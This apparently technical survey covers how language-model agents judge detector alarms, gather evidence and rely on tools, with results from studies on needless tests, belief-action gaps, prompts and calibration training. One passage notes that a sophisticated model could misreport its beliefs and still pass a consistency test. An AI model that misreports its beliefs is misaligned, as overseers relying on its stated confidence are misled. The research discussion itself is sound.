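| 10 | 1 | 91% | Ignores | Investigates |
| 100 | 1 | 99% | Ignores | Ignores |

The agents act differently only when the threshold is between 16% and 95%. Alerts about rare disasters usually have a much lower threshold, so an agent's response to them is poor evidence about whether it commits the fallacy.

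### What a further check is worth

An agent can often gather more evidence before it decides. Suppose again that the company has 10,000 logins, 100 of them by intruders, and that a miss costs 100 and a needless investigation costs 1. Without a detector, investigating every login would cost 9,900 and ignoring them all would cost 10,000. If the agent investigates only the logins the detector flags, it makes 495 needless investigations and misses 5 intruders, for a total cost of 995. This is 8,905 less than investigating every login, a saving of 0.89 per login.

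This saving is the *expected value* of the check:

value of a check = expected cost of the best decision now − expected cost of the best decision after seeing the result.

The last term is an average over the check's possible results. A check is worth buying if its value is more than its price.

Suppose the agent has the 590 flagged logins and can also run the earlier check for an unfamiliar device. A needless investigation still costs 1. The costs are totals for all 590 logins.

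| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Best decision without the check | Cost without the check | Cost with the check | Value per login |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Investigate all | 495 | 495 | 0 |
| 10 | 9% | Investigate all | 495 | 144.5 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 50% | Ignore all | 95 | 59 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 91% | Ignore all | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

In the top row, even the 2% chance of an intruder on a familiar device is above the threshold, so the agent should investigate regardless of the check's result. In the bottom row, even the 63% chance on an unfamiliar device is too low to justify investigating. The check is equally informative in every row, but it has no value in these two because it can't change the decision.

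An agent that values a check by how much it will reduce the risk of the action it already plans to take would never have a reason to run one. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that the risk of a fixed action, averaged over the check's possible results, is the same as it was before the check. In this example, 23% of the flagged logins have a 63% chance of being an intruder and the other 77% have a 2% chance, which averages out to the original 16%.

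The same principle applies to questions for the user. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures the value of a question by how much the missing fact could change the best plan. The benchmark includes some missing facts that leave the plan unchanged, as controls.

A free check can't make a lone decision-maker worse off on average, unless checking removes an option, as when a laboratory test uses up the only sample. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested this exception with time-travel puzzles in which an agent could read records and then go back to change the past, but couldn't change anything it had read about. In one puzzle, going back immediately would succeed 60% of the time, and looking at a photo first would cut this to 30%. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the information to work out both figures but didn't compare them. Across 30 puzzles with a record that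 was harmful to read, Haiku read it in 28% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. All three played almost perfectly when the rules made reading harmless.

### Relying on an imperfect partner

Chu and Huang tested whether models could weigh evidence and costs over several steps. In each of their 324 scenarios, a model worked with an unreliable partner and made three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help it improve or pay for a safer alternative. The prompt gave the partner's possible success rates, how they might change, and the cost of each action and failure. This let Chu and Huang calculate the best decision at every stage by working through every possible sequence of events.

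In one scenario, the model has three jobs to assign, first one of type X, then one of type Y, then another of type X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, which means it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and succeeds 30% of the time. The model can delegate each job for free or pay for a guaranteed backup. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability at X.

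If the first job succeeds, the partner has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last one. A failure there costs 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, less than the backup's price of 3.50. If the first job fails, that chance is 51% and the expected cost of delegating is 5.88, so the backup is better. The Y job's result should make no difference, because ability at Y is unrelated to ability at X.

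The table shows how often each of the seven models made the best decision at all three stages. It also covers 74 scenarios in which the model could pay to test part of the partnership before starting work. Testing was a mistake in 32 of these and the best choice in the other 42.

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Needless tests (of 32) | Needless tests with no value even if free | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
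|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | – | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 | 5 |

Some of DeepSeek's and Qwen's failures were formatting errors, since an unreadable answer ended the scenario and counted as a mistake.

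Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because their results could have changed the model's beliefs about the partner but not its best decision. The other 47 had some value, but less than their price. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later costs by 0.046 on average.

A needless test doesn't prove that a model misjudged the partner's reliability. The model may have bought the test because it treated failures as worse than the prompt stated. As the device check showed, a test that is worthless at one set of costs can be valuable at another. Buying it would still violate the instruction to minimize the stated costs.

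The models tended to respond to evidence in the right direction. In 36 pairs of prompts, Chu and Huang varied the partner's history or the process behind it. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their choice exactly when they should have, but Sonnet chose the best action for both prompts in only 31 pairs. In one pair, the best choice was a basic contract after the partner succeeded and a performance contract after it failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after success and a guaranteed contract after failure. They bought too much protection both times, which could mean that they underestimated the partner or gave too much weight to the consequences of failure.

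Buying many tests also didn't mean that a model was good at gathering information. In 15 other scenarios, the best first step cost slightly more upfront but revealed more about the partner. Sonnet chose the cheaper step in 14 of them and Haiku in all 15, while Sol never did. Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart in which the model could buy the information as an explicit audit. Sonnet bought the audit all seven times, but never chose the informative first step in the original versions of those seven scenarios.

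### Models that had the correct probability

Chu and Huang then gave the models the correct probabilities for the partner's hidden abilities, calculated from the rules and everything observed so far. If the models had made all their mistakes by misreading the evidence, those mistakes should have disappeared.

In this test's 24 scenarios, Luna went from 18 fully optimal runs to 19, Sonnet from 16 to 18, Haiku from 16 to 17 and DeepSeek from 20 to 22. Gemini stayed at 20 and Sol fell from 24 to 23. Qwen rose from 12 to 20, but mostly because it gave more valid answers.

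With the probabilities, the seven models avoided 18 of the mistakes they made without them but made 10 new ones, counting only valid decisions made after identical histories. Luna avoided four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku avoided six of its eight but made five new ones. Each model played each scenario only once with the probabilities and once without, so some of these differences may be random.

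A correct probability therefore doesn't guarantee a correct decision. But the experiment can't explain the 108 needless tests, because it didn't include the scenarios where models bought them.

In other experiments, models ignored probabilities they had stated themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer difficult questions or abstain. A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models almost never abstained at any penalty. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence was badly inflated, but when the researchers made it abstain whenever that confidence fell below the correct threshold, its average loss at high penalties, measured relative to the penalty, fell by 84%.

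Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found similar behaviour in six small open-weight models. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Reasoning reduced this to 5–8% for three of the six. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an even simpler case, in which a model in a grid world correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway on three moves.

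Models sometimes use their confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 39%. When given a specific threshold, Gemma gave its confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have.

### Comparing stated beliefs with actions

A model's action may also differ from its stated probability because the model acted on a different probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a way to test for this without knowing how the model weighs the consequences of its actions. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and in a separate conversation asked them to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

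Their main condition is that, among patients given the same probability, the model's action must carry no further information about who has the disease. Suppose a model gives 200 patients a probability of 30%, then diagnoses 100 of them and rules out the disease in the rest. If 45 of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only 15 of the others do, the model's actions reflect information that its stated 30% leaves out, so the stated probabilities can't be the beliefs of a rational agent. This holds whatever values the agent assigns to the possible outcomes, even if it sometimes chooses at random, provided that those values depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease.

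The second condition is that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are more useful when the disease is present. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent with those beliefs would have behaved in the same way. This doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still meet both conditions.

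They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems with 200 cases each. All 16 combinations of model and problem violated the main condition, though most of the violations were small. Knowing a model's action in addition to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Only one combination clearly violated the further condition.

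Small violations can have innocent causes. A model that rounds its estimates to the nearest 10% may act on information that the rounded estimates leave out. A violation may also occur if a model considers a missed diagnosis worse in a younger patient, because how bad it considers an error then depends on the patient's age as well as the disease.

The test also can't detect the inverse fallacy, because its two conditions concern whether a model acts on the probability it reports, not whether that probability is correct. A model that takes every alarm from a 95%-sensitive detector to be 95% likely to be right can satisfy both conditions if it acts on that number consistently.

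If the stated probabilities are usable, researchers can use them to infer how much weight on each kind of error would best explain the model's choices. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) applies this method to emergency triage, where a model that refers patients despite thinking an emergency unlikely acts as though missing one would be very bad.

Asking a model for its costs is less informative than inferring them from its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the costs that models said they would use predicted between 24% and 58% of their diagnostic decisions, while costs inferred from their choices predicted between 61% and 82%. Adding the correct probability to the prompt also changed the inferred costs, with models acting as though deferring had a higher cost. Chu and Huang's correct probabilities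 may likewise have changed the models' costs as well as their beliefs.

### Costs built into a benchmark

A benchmark that combines misses and false alarms into one score has to decide how much each matters. *SIR-Bench* combines the share of real attacks that a security agent detects with the share of benign alerts that it dismisses, and gives detection nine times the weight:

score = 10 / (9 / detection rate + 1 / dismissal rate).

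The formula printed in the paper reverses the two rates, but the reported scores fit this version. The paper weights detection more heavily because a missed attacker may steal data or spread through the network, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. The paper's agent detected 97.1% of attacks and dismissed 73.4% of benign alerts, for a score of 0.94. An agent with those rates swapped would score 0.75, although both agents would score 0.84 with equal weights.

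The score ignores the base rate, so a weight of nine does not mean that a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Suppose one agent detects every attack but dismisses only half of the benign alerts, and another gets 90% of each right. The first scores 0.91 and the second 0.90. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the first agent's mistakes also cost less on the benchmark, where 60% of alerts are real attacks. But if only 100 of 10,000 alerts are real, the first agent's mistakes cost as much as 4,950 false alarms and the second's as much as 1,080, so a developer who chose the higher score would incur more than four times the cost.

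### What an experiment has to ask

A researcher has to ask a model for both a probability and a decision to tell whether it misread the evidence or responded to costs. The researcher should ask for the probability in a separate conversation that doesn't mention costs, because mentioning them can change the answer. The small models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested changed their probabilities by about 16 to 24 percentage points more than chance would explain once payoffs appeared, although the evidence was the same. The researcher should also ask for the model's estimates of the base rate and the error rates, because a model can combine wrong numbers correctly and still get the wrong probability.

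The prompt should state how bad a miss is compared with acting on a false alarm, which sets the probability threshold above which the model should act. The researcher should vary this comparison to find the highest threshold at which the model still acts. In the missing experiment on passed solutions, the base rate is 20%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 30%. An alarm is therefore right 43% of the time, so a model that reads it correctly and follows the prompt will act at any threshold up to 43%. A model that commits the inverse fallacy will act at any threshold up to 90%, but a model that reads the alarm correctly will do the same if it treats a miss as 12 times worse than the prompt states.

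Changing the base rate can separate these two models even if their stated probabilities are unreliable.

| What the model does | Highest threshold at which it acts, base rate 20% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the alarm correctly and follows the stated costs | 43% | 14% |
| Reads the alarm correctly but treats a miss as 12 times worse | 90% | 65% |
| Commits the inverse fallacy and follows the stated costs | 90% | 90% |
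| Ignores the base rate and follows the stated costs | 75% | 75% |

An overcautious model becomes less willing to act when the condition becomes rarer, while a model that commits the inverse fallacy stays equally willing. Changing the detector's false-positive rate would then distinguish the inverse fallacy from base-rate neglect, as in the factorial design used with human participants.

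## Prompts and tool descriptions as remedies

An agent can misjudge an alarm for several reasons, so no single prompt or tool description will prevent every mistake. An agent that confuses sensitivity with predictive value needs numbers that are harder to misread. Clearer numbers won't help an agent that has none to read, or one that accepts every verdict without checking how reliable it is. The remedies in the table leave the model unchanged.

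| Error | Remedy | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse fallacy | Give counts instead of percentages | A few small tests on older models |
| Missing error rates or base rate | Put them in the tool's description | Theory only |
| Mistakes in arithmetic | Let the agent run code | Tested, mostly on other kinds of problem |
| Deference | Tell the agent to compare, verify or disclose | Tested on six models and three tools |

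### Counts in place of percentages

*Natural frequencies* are counts that come from following a single group of cases. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Of those 10, 8 had a particular symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When a new patient has the symptom, she can estimate the chance of disease from two numbers:

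8 / (8 + 95) = 7.8%.

These are the numbers from Eddy's mammogram problem. Someone who has them as percentages must instead work out

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096).

The counts need less arithmetic, and they let the physician safely ignore the base rate. The 8 and the 95 already reflect the fact that only 10 people had the disease.

This works only if both counts come from the same group. Suppose a developer tests Schnell's essay detector on 1,000 AI-written essays and 1,000 human-written ones, and reports that it flagged 950 of the first and 50 of the second. The developer chose the sizes of the two groups, so these counts don't show how common AI-written essays are. Dividing 950 by the total of 1,000 flags gives 95%, the same answer as ignoring the base rate.

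Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems to 60 students in Salzburg, who had to write down their working. When the problems used percentages, 16% of answers were correct and used a correct method, compared with 46% when they used counts. Counts also roughly halved the inverse fallacy. The share of answers that repeated the sensitivity fell from 15% to 8%, or from 23% to 12% if we include answers that adjusted it by up to five percentage points. The number of answers found by subtracting the false-positive rate from the sensitivity fell from 30 to 4.

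A second experiment, with 15 students, tested whether describing a group of people instead of one person was enough to help. The students did no better with percentages of a group than with probabilities for an individual. Changing a tool description from "a 95% chance of catching an AI-written essay" to "catches 95% of AI-written essays" probably won't help people either.

Later studies confirmed the benefit of counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students averaged 7% correct with percentages and 45% with counts over four tasks. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 30 papers and found that counts helped on average, but less when both versions of a problem came with a diagram. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*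 (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports success rates from the full meta-analysis of 4% with percentages and 24% with counts.

Weber and colleagues studied why three quarters of people still fail. They found that many people who receive counts turn them back into percentages and then get stuck on the harder calculation. They suggest schooling is part of the cause, since German students spend years solving such problems with probabilities.

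Giving counts out of different totals may also weaken the effect. Mike and Hazzan gave 153 learners their lion question and a matching one about diseased tomato bushes. The tomato question used counts, but it gave the disease rate as 1 bush in 1,000 and the false alarm rate as 5 in 100 healthy bushes, so learners still had to put the two on the same scale. The share of correct answers was 50% for the lion question and 58% for the tomato question.

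### Counts in language models

There is much less evidence on language models. In the 2023 experiment with an HIV test, counts helped every model except Llama 2. Araya gave models increasingly strong hints on the puzzle about the cat and the hidden card, first telling them to use natural frequencies, then to represent 100 cases as plastic blocks, and then to colour the blocks. The card is in book 3, next to the cat, in 18 of the 27 cases (67%) where the cat denies it.

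| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.0 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | One right book and one wrong, both by faulty reasoning | Wrong book | Right book, using Bayes' rule |
| Natural frequencies | Right book, faulty reasoning | Correct | Right book, but a probability of 50% |
| Blocks | Right book, faulty reasoning | Correct | Correct |
| Coloured blocks | Right book, faulty reasoning | Correct | Correct count, wrong colours |

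The hints changed Gemini's wording more than its reasoning. After the first hint, it described "100 scenarios" but then went back to percentages and argued that the card was probably where it usually is. With blocks, it counted the 18 cases where the cat lies but left out the 9 where the cat tells the truth. A developer who checked only the final answer would have thought the hint had worked.

The other two models often did the calculation twice. After the first hint, o3-mini solved the puzzle with Bayes' rule and then again with 1,000 imaginary cases. DeepSeek wrote more than 7,000 words. It repeatedly switched between counts and percentages, much like Weber and colleagues' participants. Araya ran each prompt only once or twice, so o3-mini's improvement could be luck.

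Counts may not help current models much when a problem states all the numbers, because models that reason before answering can usually do the arithmetic. Counts might still help an agent notice a base rate it would otherwise overlook, but whoever writes them has to know the base rate.

Counts are also awkward when an agent combines several checks, because each new result splits the group again. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) calls natural frequencies the gold standard for a single test but suggests that odds and likelihood ratios may suit successive tests better. With odds, the agent can update on each independent check with one multiplication.

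### Three descriptions of one detector

The search tool in Yang and colleagues' experiments had the description "Search the web for information. Returns search results." A developer could describe Schnell's detector more fully in at least three ways.

| What it includes | Description |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity only | "Flags AI-written essays. Catches 95% of them." |
| Both error rates and the base rate | "Flags AI-written essays. Catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human-written essays. In the courses where we measured this, AI wrote 1% of essays." |
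| Predictive value | "Flags AI-written essays. 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written." |

The first description invites the inverse fallacy because the only number it gives is the wrong one for judging a flag. Even a careful agent that knew AI wrote 1% of the essays couldn't tell how often a flag is right. It could be anywhere from 1% of the time, if the detector flags human-written essays as often as AI-written ones, to 100% of the time, if it never flags human-written essays.

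The third description is the easiest to use because the agent has nothing to calculate and no sensitivity figure to misread. It works well as long as the agent keeps seeing the same mix of cases. The mix is different for the instructor mentioned earlier, who runs the detector only on suspicious essays, 10% of which are AI-written.

| How the agent judges a flag | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
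| Reads only the sensitivity and inverts it | 95% | 95% |
| Applies Bayes' rule to the error rates and the current base rate | 16% | 68% |
| Repeats the stated predictive value | 16% | 16% |

The stated predictive value goes out of date because it describes the detector and a particular pile of essays together.

The error is usually more dangerous in the other direction, when a developer measures the predictive value on balanced data. Mike and Hazzan describe a classifier tested on 500 photos of cats and 500 of dogs. It labelled 480 of the cats and 25 of the dogs as cats, so the label "cat" was right 95% of the time. If only 1% of the photos had been of cats, the label would have been right 16% of the time.

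An agent can correct an outdated predictive value if it knows the base rate behind it:

new odds = old odds × (current prior odds / original prior odds).

For the essay detector, the old odds that a flag is right are 19:99. The prior odds have risen by a factor of 11, from 1:99 to 1:9, so the new odds that a flag is right are 19:9, a probability of 68%. The correction assumes that the detector's error rates are the same for suspicious essays as for others.

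However, the predictive value of a flag doesn't determine how reliable an all-clear is. A detector that catches only 19% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others also has a likelihood ratio of 19, so its flags are as reliable as those of Schnell's detector at any base rate. Yet if AI wrote 10% of the essays, its all-clears would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 99.4% for Schnell's. An agent needs both error rates to tell these detectors apart.

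The second description is therefore the most useful of the three, if the agent replaces the developer's base rate with its own. A version with natural frequencies would contain the same information and make the predictive value easy to work out: "Of 10,000 essays, AI wrote 100. The tool flagged 95 of those and 495 of the others." Ideally, whoever runs the agent would supply the current base rate by checking a sample of recent cases and counting how many had the condition.

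All of this follows from Bayes' rule, but no published experiment seems to have compared such descriptions in agents. An agent might also ignore the numbers, as models largely did with Yang and colleagues' reliability labels, so a developer should probably tell the agent to consider them.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Natural frequencies still leave some arithmetic to do, as von Felten and colleagues point out. An agent can avoid mistakes in that arithmetic by using Python. On Yang and colleagues' arithmetic problems, six models averaged about 86% without a tool and 99.8% with a working Python tool. Those problems were sums, logarithms and the like, but the formula for predictive value needs only the same basic operations.

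Code can't verify that an agent's inputs are right. An agent that enters a base rate of 50% for a flag from Schnell's detector will get 95% back, and one that enters a false-positive rate of zero will get 100%. Either result may look more trustworthy than a guess because a program produced it.

GPT-4's inflated estimate for pneumonia seems to have come from bad inputs, so a calculator would not have corrected it. Even giving a model the correct probability doesn't guarantee a good decision, as Chu and Huang's experiment showed.

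A developer could write a function that refuses to run without a base rate, so that the agent has to consider one. The function could also request a range. If the agent estimates that AI wrote between 0.5% and 5% of the essays, the function would report that a flag from Schnell's detector is right between 9% and 50% of the time. An agent that should act on any probability above 1% could then go ahead, while one with a threshold of 30% would need a better estimate of the base rate. This design is also untested.

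### Prompts against deference

Better numbers may not help an agent that accepts whatever a tool returns. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions to counter this, adding one at a time to the prompt. *Compare* tells the model to check the central claim against its own knowledge and the limits of the task, and to base its answer on that comparison. *Verify* tells it to respond to a conflict with one substantially different check for independent evidence. *Disclose* tells it to describe any conflict to the user and explain which claim it used.

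They tried these on six models, none of them leading models. The table shows how often the models were right when the tool's output was correct, and how often they adopted false content when it wasn't. For the sub-agent, both figures are for document summaries.

| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
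| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Python: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Python: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

Even with the best instruction, models adopted two thirds of the false search answers. The improvement is also slightly smaller than the table suggests, because Yang and colleagues counted only runs in which the search returned the false answer, and the instructions changed which runs those were. On the same questions, the instruction to compare lowered adoption by 5.3 percentage points, the one to verify by 4.0 and the one to disclose by 2.9.

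Disclosing had no clear effect on adoption with the other two tools. But its main purpose is to warn the user, and an answer that repeats a false claim does less harm if it also mentions the conflict. The adoption rate doesn't measure that benefit.

The instruction to compare lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when search results were correct. Nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models barely changed on average. The share of Qwen's runs in which it encountered the false answer also fell, from 90% to 49%. The instruction probably led Qwen to answer from memory instead of searching, and its answers from memory were right only 42% of the time.

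Whether a sceptical prompt is worthwhile depends on another base rate, the share of results that are wrong. Suppose every false answer the model avoids becomes a correct one, which is optimistic. With the average effects for search, comparing would then improve overall accuracy only if more than 3.3 / (3.3 + 5.3), or 38%, of results were wrong. For the five models that kept their accuracy, comparing could improve overall accuracy at a much lower error rate. Verifying did not measurably reduce accuracy, though extra searches take time and money.

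Comparing worked best where models had reliable knowledge to compare with. Adoption fell from 72.6% to 60.0% for facts that never change, but only from 80.3% to 76.0% for facts that change quickly. For summaries of novels, it fell from 33.0% to 11.4%, but accuracy when the summaries were correct also fell by about 10 points. For papers published after the models' training, which the models knew little about, adoption fell only from 58.2% to 54.1%.

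The best instruction also varied by model. With Python, telling GPT-5.4 mini to compare cut its adoption from 48.8% to 23.7%, while telling it to verify cut adoption only to 41.3%. For the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, the instruction to verify cut adoption from 60.4% to 31.3%, and the instruction to compare cut it only to 53.3%. With either search or Python, none of the instructions changed Gemma 4 31B's adoption much. A developer would have to test a prompt on the model that will use it.

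Verifying might work better on the open web, where a second search could find the right answer, unless the new pages had copied the same mistake.

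## Training as a remedy

Training changes the model itself, whereas a prompt has to be in the context every time. The same prompt can also help one model and do little for another. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example transcripts. In preference optimization, it learns to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, it writes several responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

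No published experiment seems to have trained a model to interpret alarms from detectors with stated error rates. Researchers have trained models in related skills, but it's uncertain how much those skills would carry over to this task.

### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a flight-booking game in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A simulated user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. A good player works out the preferences from these choices.

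The researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that plays this game ideally. It starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely. After each choice the user makes, it applies Bayes' rule, which here means ruling out every set that would have led to a different choice. It then recommends the best flight given the sets that remain.

In *Bayesian teaching*, a language model learns to imitate the Assistant's recommendations from ten conversations with each of the 624 users. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to imitate an "oracle" that already knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B, an old and fairly small model, was right in the final round. The model was not trained on hotels or shopping.

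| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Assistant was right 81% of the time on flights, compared with 33% for random guessing. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also did best on every task after Bayesian teaching, though Qwen's advantage over training on correct answers in web shopping was only 69% to 66%.

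With only a few thousand examples, a model learns more easily from the Assistant, which is often wrong, than from the oracle, which is always right, because the oracle's answers vary in ways that nothing in the conversation explains. Suppose the user's first choice makes it 60% likely that they will want flight 1 next. The Assistant recommends flight 1 every time, while the oracle recommends it in 60% of such conversations and another flight in the rest. With unlimited examples, a model could average out this variation. Likewise, for a flagged essay from a class where AI wrote 1% of the essays, a Bayesian teacher would always answer "16%", while an oracle would answer "AI" for 16 such essays in 100 and "human" for the others.

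The two kinds of training also have different effects inside the model. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, estimated Gemma's beliefs about the user from its internal activity and put them into the Assistant's exact formula. For the model trained on the Assistant's guesses, the resulting recommendations matched the Assistant's only slightly more often than the model's own recommendations did (86% compared with 84%). For the model trained on correct answers, the match rate rose from 69% to 78%, which shows that its internal activity contained information about the user that its own recommendations didn't use.

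### Whether flights resemble alarms

van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, suggest that models can absorb the core principles of Bayesian inference and use them in other domains. But hotels and web shopping also involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices, and reading a detector differs from this in two important ways.

The simulated users' preferences were all equally common, so a model that ignored base rates completely would do no worse. The users also never made a mistake, so each choice ruled out some preferences for certain, whereas an alarm from a detector with false positives rules out nothing.

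Tests with 500 human participants were more realistic, since people were sometimes inconsistent and tended to want cheap flights. The models trained on the Assistant's guesses still beat both those trained on correct answers and the Assistant itself. But they didn't clearly beat the original models in every family, because the originals already guessed well from what people usually want. Training on data where all preferences were equally common may have weakened the models' knowledge of that base rate.

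Updating on one piece of evidence after another is the skill most likely to carry over, and an agent needs it when it runs several checks on the same alert. A direct test would be easy to build, because a one-line formula gives the ideal answer for a detector. Researchers could generate alarms with many base rates and error rates, train a model on the exact probabilities, and test it on detectors it hasn't seen.

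Developers could also train the model to write down its beliefs before acting. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes training examples in which a student model recommending films first writes its estimate of the user's tastes and a score for every film. An agent trained this way on alerts would have to write down a base rate before making a decision.

### Writing problems that expose a mistake

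Bayesian teaching needs a program that can compute the ideal guess, while *DIAG* starts from a student model's mistakes. The student attempts each mathematics problem eight times. If some attempts are right and others wrong, one of each becomes a pair for preference optimization. A larger teacher model then reads a failed problem and the student's faulty working, identifies the misconception, and writes a new problem that targets it.

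In the earlier factory example, the student answered 5/8 instead of 5/7. The teacher then cut machine A's share of production to 1%, and the same shortcut gave an answer that was off by a factor of nearly 40.

The paper's explanation is that the mistake becomes obvious. But the verifier marks 5/8 as wrong in both versions, so a bigger error doesn't bring a bigger penalty. The extreme numbers help only if they lead the student to use the base rate in some of its attempts. If *p* is the chance that one attempt is right, the chance that eight attempts produce a usable pair is

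1 − *p*^8 − (1 − *p*)^8.

When training works by comparing a model's attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing if it makes the same mistake every time. The attempts need to include both right and wrong answers. If each attempt is independent and correct with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include both is 99% when *p* is 50%, but only 8% when *p* is 1%.

DIAG raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight mathematics benchmarks from 48.4 to 52.8. Problems that the same teacher wrote without seeing the mistakes raised it to 50.9. Hiding the student's faulty working from the teacher lowered DIAG's score to 52.1, and hiding the failed problem as well lowered it to 51.3. None of the benchmarks measures base-rate neglect separately, so we don't know whether the follow-up problems corrected it. The teacher also writes the answer key, so a teacher that neglected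 base rates would mark 5/8 as correct.

The factory follow-up barely exposes the inverse fallacy, so a teacher would need to diagnose that error separately with different numbers, such as those for a detector with low sensitivity and very few false positives.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues, who found that search made agents more confident in wrong answers, used reinforcement learning to correct this. Their agents gave a confidence, *q*, with each answer. One reward, which other researchers had proposed, was

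right answer: 1 − (1 − *q*)²
wrong answer: −*q*².

An agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. But at zero confidence, a right answer gets no reward, the same as a wrong one. An honest agent with a chance *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p*², so improving from 0% to 10% on a hard question raises its average reward by only 0.01.

Xuan and colleagues therefore gave every right answer an extra point:

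right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − *q*)²)
wrong answer: −β₂ × *q*².

If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, an honest agent earns *p* + *p*², and the same improvement adds 0.11. The two weights should be equal, because if β₂ were twice β₁, an agent that was 50% sure would do best by reporting 33% confidence.

The table shows results on factual questions from a set the researchers didn't use in training. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between an agent's confidence and how often it was right.

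| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correctness only | 34.8% | 61 |
| | Without the extra point | 21.2% | 3 |
| | With the extra point | 36.6% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 40.7% | 44 |
| | Without the extra point | 24.4% | 5 |
| | With the extra point | 40.9% | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 42.2% | 29 |
| | Without the extra point | 33.1% | 4 |
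| | With the extra point | 41.8% | 11 |

Without the extra point, the agents became almost perfectly calibrated but much less accurate. With it, they kept their accuracy and still cut the calibration error by more than half. They also got better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, so they weren't just lowering their confidence on every answer.

The improvement held when the quality of the tool changed. With a live search engine, the 3B model's accuracy rose to 76%, and it was still better calibrated than a copy trained only for correctness. Calibration also improved when the tool was Python, but on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, calibration error only fell from 69 points to 57.

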